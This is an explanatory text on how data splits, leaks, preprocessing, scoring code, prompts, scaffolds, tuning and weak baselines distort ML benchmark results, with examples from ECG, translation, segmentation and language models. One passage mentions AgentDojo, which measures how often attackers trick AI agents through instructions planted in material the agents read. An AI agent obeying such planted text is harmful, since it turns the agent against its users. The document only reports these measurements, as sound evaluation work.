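Unlike the Kermany study, researchers using the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database have run neural networks under both kinds of split. The database contains 48 half-hour heart recordings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) from 47 patients, with about 110,000 labelled beats, or some 2,300 per recording. If someone splits the beats at random, practically every patient in the test part is also in the training part.

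The American standard for testing programs that classify heartbeats prescribes heartbeat classes and metrics but doesn't specify a training and test split, as Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*. Many papers now use a split by patient from De Chazal and colleagues. It leaves out four recordings of patients with pacemakers and puts 22 recordings in each set. The split still has a small leak, because recordings 201 and 202 come from the same patient but are in different sets.

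In *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks under both kinds of split. These networks consist of simple yes-or-no operations and are meant for devices such as pacemakers. The team also reran an earlier network of the same type. In *A Multi-Class ECG Signal Classifier Using a Binarized Depthwise Separable CNN*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did something similar with a network whose parameters are single bits. The last row of the table gives a result by Xing and colleagues that Silva and colleagues cite.

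| Network | Beats of each patient in both parts: accuracy (%) | Split by patient: accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates (Mommen and colleagues) | 98.35 | 94.28 | 4.1 |
| Earlier logic gates, rerun | 97.47 | 91.13 | 6.3 |
| Single-bit network (Zhang and colleagues) | 96.6 | 92.1 | 4.5 |
| Spiking network (Xing and colleagues) | 98.26 | 92.07 | 6.2 |

The drops matter more than their size suggests, because about 89% of the beats in the patient-split test are normal. A program that always answered "normal" would therefore score about 89%, only 2 points below the earlier logic-gate network. Patient overlap may not fully explain the drops, because Mommen and colleagues also trained on a smaller share of the beats under the split by patient (about half) than under the random split (67%).

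The difference between two models was also much smaller with the random split. Mommen and colleagues' network scored 0.9 points higher than the earlier one when beats were split at random, and 3.2 points higher on new patients. Someone who saw only the random-split results might reasonably conclude that the new design offered little improvement.

Detection falls most for rare classes when the test beats come from new patients. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested one network from 2017 under both splits. For supraventricular beats, which are abnormal beats that start above the heart's main chambers, the network found 90.0% when beats were split at random and 9.7% when it was tested on new patients. For fusion beats, which blend a normal and an abnormal beat, detection fell from 87.5% to 0.5%. Overall accuracy largely hides these failures because most beats are normal.

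The choice of split can also affect model size and prediction time. To handle new patients, Zhang and colleagues needed a slightly larger network, which took 3,785 clock cycles per beat instead of 3,087. At the chip's speed of 100 kHz, that is about 38 milliseconds instead of 31. A paper that reported only the smaller network's results would show higher accuracy and a shorter prediction time.

Zhang and colleagues used the easier split for their main results because most earlier papers on ECG hardware had done so, and they wanted a fair comparison. This is sensible, but it also keeps a weak test in use. Silva and colleagues describe another small model, by Ribeiro and colleagues, that takes up 93 kB, needs 7.65 milliseconds per prediction and reaches 99.6% without the patient split. That is 5.3 points above Mommen and colleagues' 94.28% on new patients, a gap within the range of drops in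 the table above, where only the split differs.

Having the same patient in both the training and test sets is sometimes acceptable. Silva and colleagues mention a wearable system that trains on general data plus five minutes of the wearer's heartbeats. Such a device should be tested on later beats from the same person. A random split would still make the test too easy, because the training set would include beats from before and after each test beat.

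Testing on a split by patient shows little about how well a model will work on recordings made elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained a system on MIT-BIH and tested it on other public ECG datasets. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 on new MIT-BIH patients, 0.93 on a second dataset and 0.55 on a third, INCART. A version trained on INCART scored 0.92 on MIT-BIH. So how much a model's score drops on a new dataset depends heavily on the data it was trained on.

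### A leak before the final split

A correct split at the last step does not help if an earlier step has already used the test data, as happened in research on predicting how people rate image and video quality. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* (Götz-Hahn, Hosu and Saupe, 2020) examined five papers that had reported results well above the best in the field.

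Four of the methods fine-tune a pretrained network on rated images or video frames, use it to turn each item into a list of numbers, and train a final predictor on those lists. Götz-Hahn and colleagues rebuilt the methods and identified the likely mistakes. In DeepBIQ and the two video methods, the fine-tuning stage used test data, so the lists used to train the final predictor contained information about the test ratings. The video methods also did not properly separate validation data from training data.

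The scores below are rank correlations, which equal 1 if the model puts the items in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Method | Dataset | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-SVR | KoNViD-1k (videos) | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| CNN-LSTM | KoNViD-1k (videos) | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| DeepBIQ | LIVE in the Wild (images) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| DeepBIQ | TID2013 (images) | 0.96 | 0.64 |
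| MultiGAP-NRIQA | KADID-10k (images) | 0.97 | 0.81 |

After correction, the methods scored well below earlier results they had appeared to beat. Götz-Hahn and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores of the fifth method, DeepRN, even by adding the leaks its author had told them about. Saupe co-authored DeepRN, so the team was also criticising one of its own papers.

Götz-Hahn and colleagues worry most about the effect on other researchers' work. Progress in this field usually comes in small steps, so a researcher who improved on the best valid correlation would still have been far below the false record of 0.85, and reviewers would probably have rejected the paper. Anyone who used 0.85 as a baseline in a comparison table would have repeated the error.

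### When the official split is the problem

Using the official split is the simplest way to avoid these problems, but official splits have faults too. The Kermany test set is fairly small and differs from the training images. Other official test sets are even smaller. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) studied a benchmark for finding blurred areas, pen marks and other defects in microscope slides. Its usual test set has 24 slides, but four of them contain 70% of the marked area that counts towards the score. They calculated that the 24 slides carry about as much information as six equally weighted ones. When they compared the usual split with random splits of the same slides, it fell at the 7th percentile, so it is not typical.

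An official split can also leak. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traces images in public brain-tumour collections to an original release of 3,064 scan slices from 233 patients. In one collection, the official test part has 1,600 images, of which 201 could be matched to that release. For 192 of these (95.5%), another slice from the same patient is in the training part. Results from two papers that use this split can be compared with each other, but they provide little evidence of how well either model would work on new patients.

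A test set can also be overused, because over years of publications researchers may keep the ideas that happen to suit its images. Vangala and colleagues point to earlier work in which newly collected test sets revealed drops in accuracy that the original ones had not shown. A new random split of the old data does little to fix this, because the field has already worked with the images in the new test set. Collecting new images is better, though much more expensive.

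Not all of these faults require a new split. A test part that differs from the training part may be worth keeping, since a model in use will also be given unfamiliar data. If only the validation part is inadequate, researchers can replace that part alone, as Vangala and colleagues did. They still tested on nearly the same images as others who used the official split.

A new test part is justified if the official one shares patients with the training part, contains too few examples of an important class, or cannot be used to answer the question at hand, such as how well a model works at a new hospital. Its design must not depend on the results. *TransECG-SSL* (2026) is a good example for heartbeats. It put each patient in only one part and balanced the rare classes, with about two training patients for every test patient. It made the split from patient identifiers and class counts alone, before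 training any model.

Some datasets have no patient identifiers. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, checked all 142 recordings of the condition against one another for near-duplicates. It found none that would help a model that relies on beat shape. The paper acknowledges that this check could miss two recordings of the same patient made years apart.

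When the split changes, every earlier result in the table has to be replaced. Suppose the developers of model C divide the leaf photographs by plant. They can no longer copy B's 92.0% or download B's weights, because B probably trained on plants that are now in the test part. They have to train B again on the new training part and choose its settings and threshold again on the new validation part. As the video case shows, they must also repeat any earlier stage that used the leaf data. B can keep its pretraining on outside pictures if those pictures do not include the test plants.

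If C can also be trained and tested on the official split, its paper should report that score in a separate column, so that readers can see how much the split matters. The paper should also publish the list of files in each part of its own split. Otherwise the next team will have to draw another split and retrain both models.

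## Preprocessing, test settings and scoring code

Two teams can run the same trained model on the same 1,000 leaf photographs and still report different scores, because their programs may process the photographs or the model's output differently.

### One photograph from file to score

Some teams remove blurred or damaged photographs from the test set when they load the pictures and labels. Model B labels 920 of the 1,000 test photographs correctly, or 92%. If its authors had removed 40 blurred ones, of which B got only 20 right, they would have reported 900 out of 960, or 93.8%. That would be higher than Model C's 93.1% on the full set.

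Many networks expect a fixed image size, often 224 by 224 pixels. One common method shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then cuts a 224-pixel square from the middle. In this example, the square covers only about half of the photograph and misses the rust spot. Another method squeezes the whole photograph into the square, which keeps the spot but makes the leaf narrower.

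Normalisation then rescales the pixel values, usually by subtracting the mean of a training set and dividing by its standard deviation. A network generally works best with the normalisation used in its own training. If C tests B's downloaded weights on images normalised for C's model, B will probably do worse, and readers will blame B's design. It is therefore usually fairer to start from the same files and give each model its own normalisation than to treat both models identically.

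Some authors run the network on several views of each picture, such as different crops and mirror images, and average the outputs. Suppose B gives a probability of rust of 0.46 for the central crop and 0.62 for a crop further left. The average is 0.54, so with a threshold of 0.5 the leaf is classified as rusted, whereas the central crop alone would classify it as healthy. Ten views also take roughly ten times as much computation as one, so a ten-view accuracy should not be reported with a one-view prediction time.

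The threshold is also a choice, and on the Kermany chest X-rays that choice changed balanced accuracy by 0.09 on average. Finally, the scoring code compares each answer with its label and combines the results into one number.

### Texts paired with the wrong labels

Errors can occur as early as the label lookup. In 2026, Petkar and colleagues reported that language models classifying papers in the Cora citation benchmark reached only 28.7% to 29.7% accuracy when given the texts without the citation links. They concluded that the links alone were enough for this dataset.

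Podstawski read the code released with that study. The loader pairs the text at position i in the original Cora file with the label at position i in another copy of the dataset, which lists the papers in a different order. The labels in the two files agree at only 18.4% of positions.

To measure the effect of the error, Podstawski rebuilt the loading step and trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, using five random splits. The classifier scored 29.1% with the faulty pairing and 80.9% with the correct one. Always choosing the most common topic would have scored 30.4%. The texts are therefore very informative, contrary to what the published figures suggest.

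Podstawski could not determine whether the released loader produced the published result. The faulty pairing is the most likely explanation, because it gives almost exactly the published accuracy. Comparing the score with the score from always giving the most common answer would have been an easy way to spot a possible problem.

### A step missing from the description

Moutselos and Maglogiannis rebuilt a published detector of defects in microscope slides without having its code. The published description did not explain how to restrict the detector to tissue, which is necessary because false alarms on the empty background would otherwise dominate the score. They wrote their own rule, which keeps only the parts of a slide that are colourful or dark enough.

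Blurred tissue tends to be pale, so the rule often mistakes it for background. It excluded 41.4% of the area marked as out of focus, but only 2.6% of the area marked as air bubbles. The scoring code ignores excluded areas, so the detector loses nothing by missing them. This step alone shifted the sensitivity for one kind of defect by 0.36. (Sensitivity is the share of the marked area that the detector finds.)

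Two detectors can still be compared on the same kind of defect if both use the same rule, but such a table is not evidence that a detector handles blur better than air bubbles. A sensitivity copied from a paper that used a different rule would also be a poor baseline, and readers could not tell because the published description omits the rule.

The training data were just as hard to reconstruct. The original paper reports 63,000 clean image patches for training, while Moutselos and Maglogiannis obtained 2,185 from their 16 training slides. The original paper does not give the spacing between patches or the minimum amount of tissue required in each, and either could account for much of the difference.

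### One translation, several BLEU scores

In translation, a change to the scoring alone can be worth more than the lead of one system over another. To compute BLEU, a program finds for each length n from one to four words the share pₙ of the machine's word sequences that also occur in the human reference. The score is

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the translation length.

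The score depends on what the program treats as a word. Suppose the reference is "It was late, he said." and the machine translation is "It was late, she said." If the program splits the text only at spaces, four of the five words and two of the four word pairs match, so p₁ is 80% and p₂ is 50%. If it also treats punctuation marks as separate words, six of seven words and four of six pairs match, which raises p₁ to 86% and p₂ to 67% for the same translation.

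Marie and colleagues tested this on two systems from a 2020 translation competition. They left the translations as they were and changed only how they processed the output and reference text before scoring.

| Text processing before scoring | Tohoku-AIP-NTT, Japanese to English (BLEU) | Volctrans, Chinese to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| All letters in lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
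| Punctuation standardised | 25.5 | 37.8 |
| Split into words | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Split, punctuation standardised | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| Split more aggressively, punctuation standardised | 27.8 | 39.5 |

Without extra processing, the best rival system, NiuTrans, scored 26.6, which was 1.1 points higher than Tohoku-AIP-NTT. Copying 27.8 for Tohoku-AIP-NTT from one paper and 26.6 for NiuTrans from another would reverse the order. The choice of metric can also reverse it. Tohoku-AIP-NTT came first with human judges and on chrF, which compares short sequences of letters instead of words.

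Marie and colleagues give this SacreBLEU signature for their unprocessed BLEU scores, here with Japanese to English as the language pair:

`BLEU+c.mixed+l.ja-en+#.1+s.exp+t.wmt20+tok.13a+v.1.5.0`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c.mixed | Capital letters count |
| l.ja-en | Japanese to English |
| #.1 | One reference translation |
| s.exp | How the program treats sequence lengths with no matches |
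| t.wmt20 | The test set |
| tok.13a | The rule for splitting text into words |
| v.1.5.0 | The version of SacreBLEU |

Authors often omit the SacreBLEU signature, and it doesn't record everything done to the text before scoring. SacreBLEU computed every score in the text-processing table, but it was given different text each time. It is safest to give SacreBLEU the system's plain output and an unmodified reference.

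### Filtering the training sentences

A signature does not cover the training data either. Translation researchers often remove long sentences before training to save time or memory, and Marie and colleagues say this is so common that papers rarely describe it. They trained the same kind of network several times with different length limits, counted in word pieces. They also varied truecasing, which changes letters capitalized only because they start a sentence.

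| Longest sentence kept | Truecasing | English to German (BLEU) | Japanese to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | No | 31.5 | 21.1 |
| 120 | Yes | 30.9 | 20.4 |
| 100 | Yes | 30.8 | 20.5 |
| 80 | Yes | 29.8 | 20.0 |
| 60 | Yes | 26.6 | 18.5 |

English-to-German scores range from 26.6 to 31.5, but the runs with those two scores differ in truecasing as well as in length limit. Lowering only the length limit, from 120 to 60, reduced the score by 4.3 points, from 30.9 to 26.6. Most of that loss came in the last step, from 80 to 60, while the step from 120 to 100 made almost no difference. A researcher who lowered the limit to fit a large model into memory could lose several points without realizing that the length filter was the cause.

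### Averaging per image or over the whole set

Even with identical answers for every test image, two papers can differ in how they combine them. This matters most in segmentation, where a model marks an area instead of naming a class. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), as for the cashew maps. With Iᵢ and Uᵢ for the intersection and the union of the predicted and true areas in image i, and N images, there are two common averages:

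per-image IoU = (1/N) × Σ (Iᵢ / Uᵢ)

pooled IoU = Σ Iᵢ / Σ Uᵢ

Suppose models B and C mark the diseased area on two leaves, one with a diseased patch of 900 pixels and the other with a patch of 100. Neither model marks any healthy pixels, so the union of the marked area and the true patch is always the size of the true patch.

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 810 / 900 = 0.90 | 630 / 900 = 0.70 |
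| Small patch | 20 / 100 = 0.20 | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Per-image IoU | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Pooled IoU | 830 / 1,000 = 0.83 | 710 / 1,000 = 0.71 |

C has the higher per-image score, which counts every leaf equally, and B has the higher pooled score, which counts every pixel equally. The per-image score is better for catching disease early, because early patches are small, while the pooled score may be better for estimating the total damaged area of a crop.

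If the test set also includes a healthy leaf on which both models correctly mark nothing, the leaf's IoU is 0 divided by 0, so the scoring code needs a rule for it. Counting the leaf as 1 gives per-image scores of 0.70 for B and 0.83 for C, and counting it as 0 gives 0.37 and 0.50. C leads under either rule, but B would appear to lead by 0.70 to 0.50 if B's score came from the first rule and C's from the second. The pooled scores do not change, because the leaf adds nothing to either sum.

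Pang and Zhao (2026) studied such choices in *From Formulas to Protocols*. They divide a segmentation metric into five steps: the form of the prediction (probabilities or a thresholded mask), what the code extracts from it (whole regions, separate objects or edges), how the code matches the prediction to the ground truth, the formula, and how the code reports the result. Another choice is when to average over images. They generated 300 artificial maps, made four kinds of imperfect prediction for each, and changed one choice at a time. The table shows per-image IoU at three thresholds.

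| Threshold | Confident | Unsure | Too large | Small parts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.596 | **0.792** | 0.427 | 0.508 |
| 0.50 | **0.700** | 0.380 | 0.475 | 0.552 |
| 0.75 | 0.468 | 0.000 | **0.531** | 0.456 |

A different set of predictions scores best at each threshold. Some protocols involve trying every threshold and reporting the best score, which moved the unsure predictions from last place to first. A model's user can expect that score only if they already know the best threshold.

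A fifth of the maps were empty. The confident predictions scored 0.700 when an empty map with an empty prediction counted as 0, and 0.900 when it counted as 1. Pooling did not change the order of the four kinds of prediction in this test, but it nearly hid one type of error. With empty maps left out, the predictions with small parts missing scored 0.186 lower than the confident ones per image, but only 0.034 lower when Pang and Zhao pooled the pixels. These predictions are artificial, so the results show how a protocol can affect a ranking, not how often this happens in published tables.

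Standard BLEU is also a pooled score, so a single sentence can strongly affect it. Marie and colleagues replaced the last sentence of the Tohoku-AIP-NTT output with one word repeated 10,000 times, and BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. An average of sentence scores would hardly have changed.

The choice of which cases to include in the average can have a similar effect. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can trick an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) recalculated its results from the same recorded attacks. Under the published rule, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in 20.8% of cases and against GPT-4o-mini in 27.2%. Under a rule that also considers whether the agent was useful, the figures were 32.0% and 19.7%, which reversed the order. Claude 3.5 was the safest under both rules. Qin and Tong class the second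 rule as disputed, and the order stays the same under the two rules they fully accept.

### Prompts and scoring methods for language models

To test a language model, researchers have to word the question (the prompt), decide how many solved examples to put before it, limit the length of the reply, and find the answer in it. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 settings. Twenty-four of these combine six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats. The other two use likelihood scoring, in which the program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and picks the most probable one, without having the model write anything.

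| Model | Reference setting (%) | Lowest of 26 (%) | Highest of 26 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0 | 30.6 | 88.6 |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2 | 52.0 | 83.2 |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9 | 55.9 | 80.4 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 |

The top-ranked model also changes. gemma4-31b ranks first in all 12 settings that use the two plainest letter formats, and qwen3-14b ranks first in all six that use digits instead of letters. Under likelihood scoring, mixtral-8x7b, which ranks eleventh in the reference setting, is practically tied for first with llama3.3-70b.

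Parupudi considers all 26 settings defensible, but a low score does not always mean that the model chose more wrong answers. The models could write only eight tokens (word pieces), and the program counted a reply as wrong if it found no valid letter or digit in it. A reply that began with a sentence of explanation would have been cut off and marked wrong, even if the correct answer would have followed. The analysis does not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so part of the 58-point range for gemma4-31b may come from the format of the replies. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and models with up to 70 billion parameters.

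Scoring by likelihood instead of by written answers can raise one model's score and lower another's. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, compared the two methods on one benchmark. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by likelihood and 45.7% on written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. The scoring method changed which model ranked higher, and no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other.

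### Token limits and answer extraction

Experiments that change only the limit on reply length show the effect of cut-off replies most clearly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with different limits on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

| Limit (tokens) | Correct (%) | Replies cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
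| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

Most replies ended on their own before 512 tokens, and in a separate run, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 brought no further gain. The share of replies cut off is useful to report beside the score, since a high share means the limit is hurting the model's performance. Models that reason at length before answering need far more tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and some companies that host the model set lower limits.

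Even when a reply is finished, its score depends on the rule used to extract the answer. Verma scored one saved set of replies in three ways. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%. Taking the number after the benchmark's answer marker gave 87.9%, because some replies put the final value elsewhere. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign gave only 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

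Scores can also depend on the solved examples included in the prompt, and the order of the examples can matter more than their number. With Qwen3-14B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Verma got 77.2% with no examples and 75.2% with five. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, five orders of the same five examples gave scores from 35.8%, for the original order, to 69.8%. One model and five orders are too few to say how large the effect usually is.

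Papers also differ in how they handle multiple prompts. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of evaluation choices for models without chat training, compares using one prompt per task, averaging over all available prompts, and keeping the best result. The best result is never lower than the average, so comparing a new model's best result with a baseline's average favors the new model.

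### How large the differences usually are

These experiments include some deliberately extreme settings, and ordinary differences are smaller. Epoch AI found that four evaluation libraries each used a different prompt for the GPQA-Diamond questions. Their default temperatures, which control how random the replies are, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with one setup varied about as much. In the cybersecurity audit, switching between no examples, four examples and step-by-step reasoning changed a model's score by a median of 7 points, and by 40 at most.

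*dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a family of language models, rescored four earlier models with its own code and compared 18 results with the published ones. The median difference was about 2 points, but results on two programming tests differed by about 13. On one of these, HumanEval, Dream-7B scored 44.5%, compared with a published 57.9%.

The authors used one fixed way of generating text for every model, whereas Dream-7B's released scripts use different settings for generating or cleaning up the code. As with normalisation, a single setting makes the procedure equal but may suit one model better than another. This is another reason to print the published score beside the rerun score.

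### Tools and agents

There are more choices to make when a model works as an agent, for example by repairing software over many steps. A program called a scaffold supplies the model's instructions and tools, passes back the results, and decides when to retry or stop. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on a smaller version of the benchmark, and contrasts them with the 2 to 4 points that papers present as meaningful progress.

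Even the programming interface used to reach a model can affect its score. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points lower on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through the common standard interface than through MiniMax's own. The standard interface is convenient for comparing many companies' models, but here it would have made MiniMax's model look much weaker.

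Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do. A table that compares a new model in its own polished scaffold with a baseline in a standard one serves neither purpose. If the new model leads by 10 points, the scaffold could account for the whole lead.

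## Training recipe, tuning effort and weak baselines

Even when two models are tested on the same photographs and scored by the same code, the newer one may score higher because it was trained better. Suppose model B was trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) with simple augmentation, meaning random changes such as mirroring that make the training images more varied. Five combinations of settings were tried, including the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. Model C was trained for 300 epochs with newer augmentation, starting from a network pretrained on ten times as many pictures, and fifty combinations of settings were tried. Any of these differences could explain C's lead of 1.1 points, and none of them is part of C's architecture.

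A small calculation shows what the extra trials alone can do. Suppose that a model's accuracy depends on its settings and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 88% and 93%. The best of n random trials then has an expected accuracy of

88 + 5 × n / (n + 1)

This gives 92.2% for five trials and 92.9% for fifty, so two identical architectures would end up 0.7 points apart. The gain is not just luck, because the better settings do produce a better model, but it comes from the extra tuning and not from the architecture.

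### Equal tuning for old and new methods

A comparison with a matched tuning budget gives every model the same number of trials, or the same amount of computation, to find its settings, and uses the same rule to choose each model's best trial on validation data. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) used such a budget to re-examine the field of metric learning, which trains a network to place pictures of the same thing close together so that a program can find similar pictures. Papers in the field often propose a new loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise. Many had reported results more than twice as good as those of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006.

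Musgrave and colleagues compared 14 methods on three datasets, using the same pretrained network, batch size and augmentation for all. They tuned each method with 50 trials of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings. They scored every trial by cross-validation within the training data, then trained each method ten times with its best settings. The table shows how often the picture nearest to a test picture belonged to the same class.

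| Loss | Year | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Online products (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The contrastive loss had the highest score of all 14 methods on the birds dataset. On the other two datasets, the best newer losses beat it by 3 to 4 points, which is some progress but far less than a doubling.

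Some of the low baseline scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose implementation formed only N/2 pairs from a batch of N pictures, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs for a batch of 32. Most later papers repeated its scores. Other papers gave their own method a better starting network. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet-50, while the competing methods had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 scored 48.7% on birds and GoogleNet 41.1%.

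Even with the matched budget, FastAP was at a disadvantage because Musgrave and colleagues fixed the batch size at 32. When they repeated the bird experiment with a batch size of 256, FastAP improved a lot and caught up with the rest. Its low score in the table is therefore partly due to the batch size, which the search did not tune.

### An old network with a new recipe

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) showed how much training matters for ResNet-50, a 2015 image network that many papers use as a baseline. They kept the architecture unchanged and developed three training recipes, A1 to A3. All accuracies below are for the unmodified network on ImageNet.

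| Recipe | Epochs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet | 90 | 75.3 |
| PyTorch library | 90 | 76.1 |
| DeiT | 300 | 78.4 |
| FAMS | 400 | 79.5 |
| A3 | 100 | 78.1 |
| A2 | 300 | 79.8 |
| A1 | 600 | 80.4 |

Longer training explains only part of the gain. A3 trains for only ten more epochs than the PyTorch recipe and uses smaller images, yet it scores 2 points higher. It uses newer augmentation, a different loss and a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters).

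The choice of training recipe can reverse a comparison. EfficientNet-B1 has a published accuracy of 79.1%, which is 3 points above ResNet-50's PyTorch score but 1.3 points below its A1 score. Training EfficientNet-B1 with the new recipes raised its accuracy only slightly, to 79.4% at best, but Wightman and colleagues had tuned these recipes for ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B1 is still the smaller network, with 7.8 million parameters against 25.6 million.

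One possible solution is to train both networks with the same recipe. Wightman and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer (a different type of network) of about the same size. They worked hard to find a good 300-epoch recipe for each network, then trained both networks with both recipes.

| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 (%) | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S (%) |
|---|---|---|
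| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

Each network wins when both are trained with its own recipe, so researchers could report either one as better and truthfully say that they trained both identically. It seems fairest to compare each network at its best, which puts DeiT-S ahead by 0.5 points. Wightman and colleagues agree that each architecture should ideally have its own best recipe, but consider this unrealistic with limited time and computing power.

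A matched tuning budget is a practical substitute, since it lets each model have different settings. It has several weaknesses:

- Fifty trials cover three settings much better than ten.
- If one model takes ten times as long to train, equal numbers of trials mean very unequal amounts of computation.
- The search range may include good values for one model and miss them for the other.
- Some models start with settings that other researchers have already refined for years.

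Object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in a picture, is an example of the last problem. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) finds that recent detectors have implicitly overfitted to COCO, the standard dataset, through specially designed architectures, learning-rate schedules and augmentation. Running fifty new tuning trials for every model would not remove the advantage this gives those detectors on COCO.

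### Different pretraining data

Tuning cannot make up for a difference in pretraining data. RF-DETR builds on an earlier detector, LW-DETR, but replaces its pretrained image network with DINOv2. The smallest RF-DETR beats the smallest LW-DETR by more than 5 points on COCO. This is a fair comparison of two finished systems, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from the new design. Robinson and colleagues, who developed RF-DETR, say that DINOv2's pretrained weights considerably improve accuracy on small datasets.

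This problem is very common in research on satellite images. In the audit by Corley and colleagues, 94 of the 126 papers that named their pretraining data used a combination of datasets that appeared in no other paper. The most popular pretraining dataset appeared in only nine. The audit also cites an earlier study that compared satellite models with ordinary networks pretrained on ImageNet. The satellite models' advantage on common classification benchmarks shrank or vanished once image sizes and data distributions were held constant.

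They do not ask everyone to pretrain on the same data, and they accept that a new or private dataset can be a paper's main contribution. But a paper that credits its architecture for its results should include an experiment that keeps the data fixed and changes only the architecture.

### Baselines with faulty training or scoring

A baseline is sometimes weak because of an unnoticed software error. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in the training of language models for mathematics. In the standard method, the model first learns from worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), then practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers (reinforcement learning). Several recent papers mixed the two stages and reported better results than the standard method.

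Two software errors weakened the baselines in many of these papers. To save memory, training programs split each batch of examples into smaller pieces and add up the parameter corrections computed from each piece. In one common configuration, the DeepSpeed library passed on only the corrections from the first piece. The other error, in the OpenRLHF software, gave every piece equal weight regardless of how much text it contained. Limozin and colleagues fixed the errors separately and together, and trained three times in each case.

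| Supervised fine-tuning | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| With both errors | 48.3 |
| Weighting fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software without DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The last two rows match closely, which is good evidence that the repair is complete. The error in DeepSpeed lowered only the baselines' scores, because the new methods did not use DeepSpeed.

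After the repair, the standard two-stage method averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best published score for a mixed method, set by SRFT. SRFT still led on three tests outside mathematics, by 62.5% to 59.9%. SRFT's own fine-tuning baseline was weak for a different reason: its learning rate was ten times lower, and other settings were also unsuitable. When Limozin and colleagues ran the baseline with better settings, its score rose from 48.3% to 53.8%, which reduced SRFT's lead over it from 7.6 points to 2.1.

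Limozin and colleagues also reran two of the mixed methods, once each, and got lower scores than the original papers reported. LUFFY, for example, averaged 46.3% instead of 50.1%. These lower scores could have made the comparison unfair to the mixed methods, but the standard method also beats the published scores.

A baseline's score can also be too low when the baseline needs no new training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models. These papers report how much a model improves, so the baseline is the same model before the new training. Chandak and colleagues compared the papers' baseline scores with scores from the models' developers and from standardised evaluations. In most of the papers the baseline score was much too low, and in quite a few the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested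 properly.

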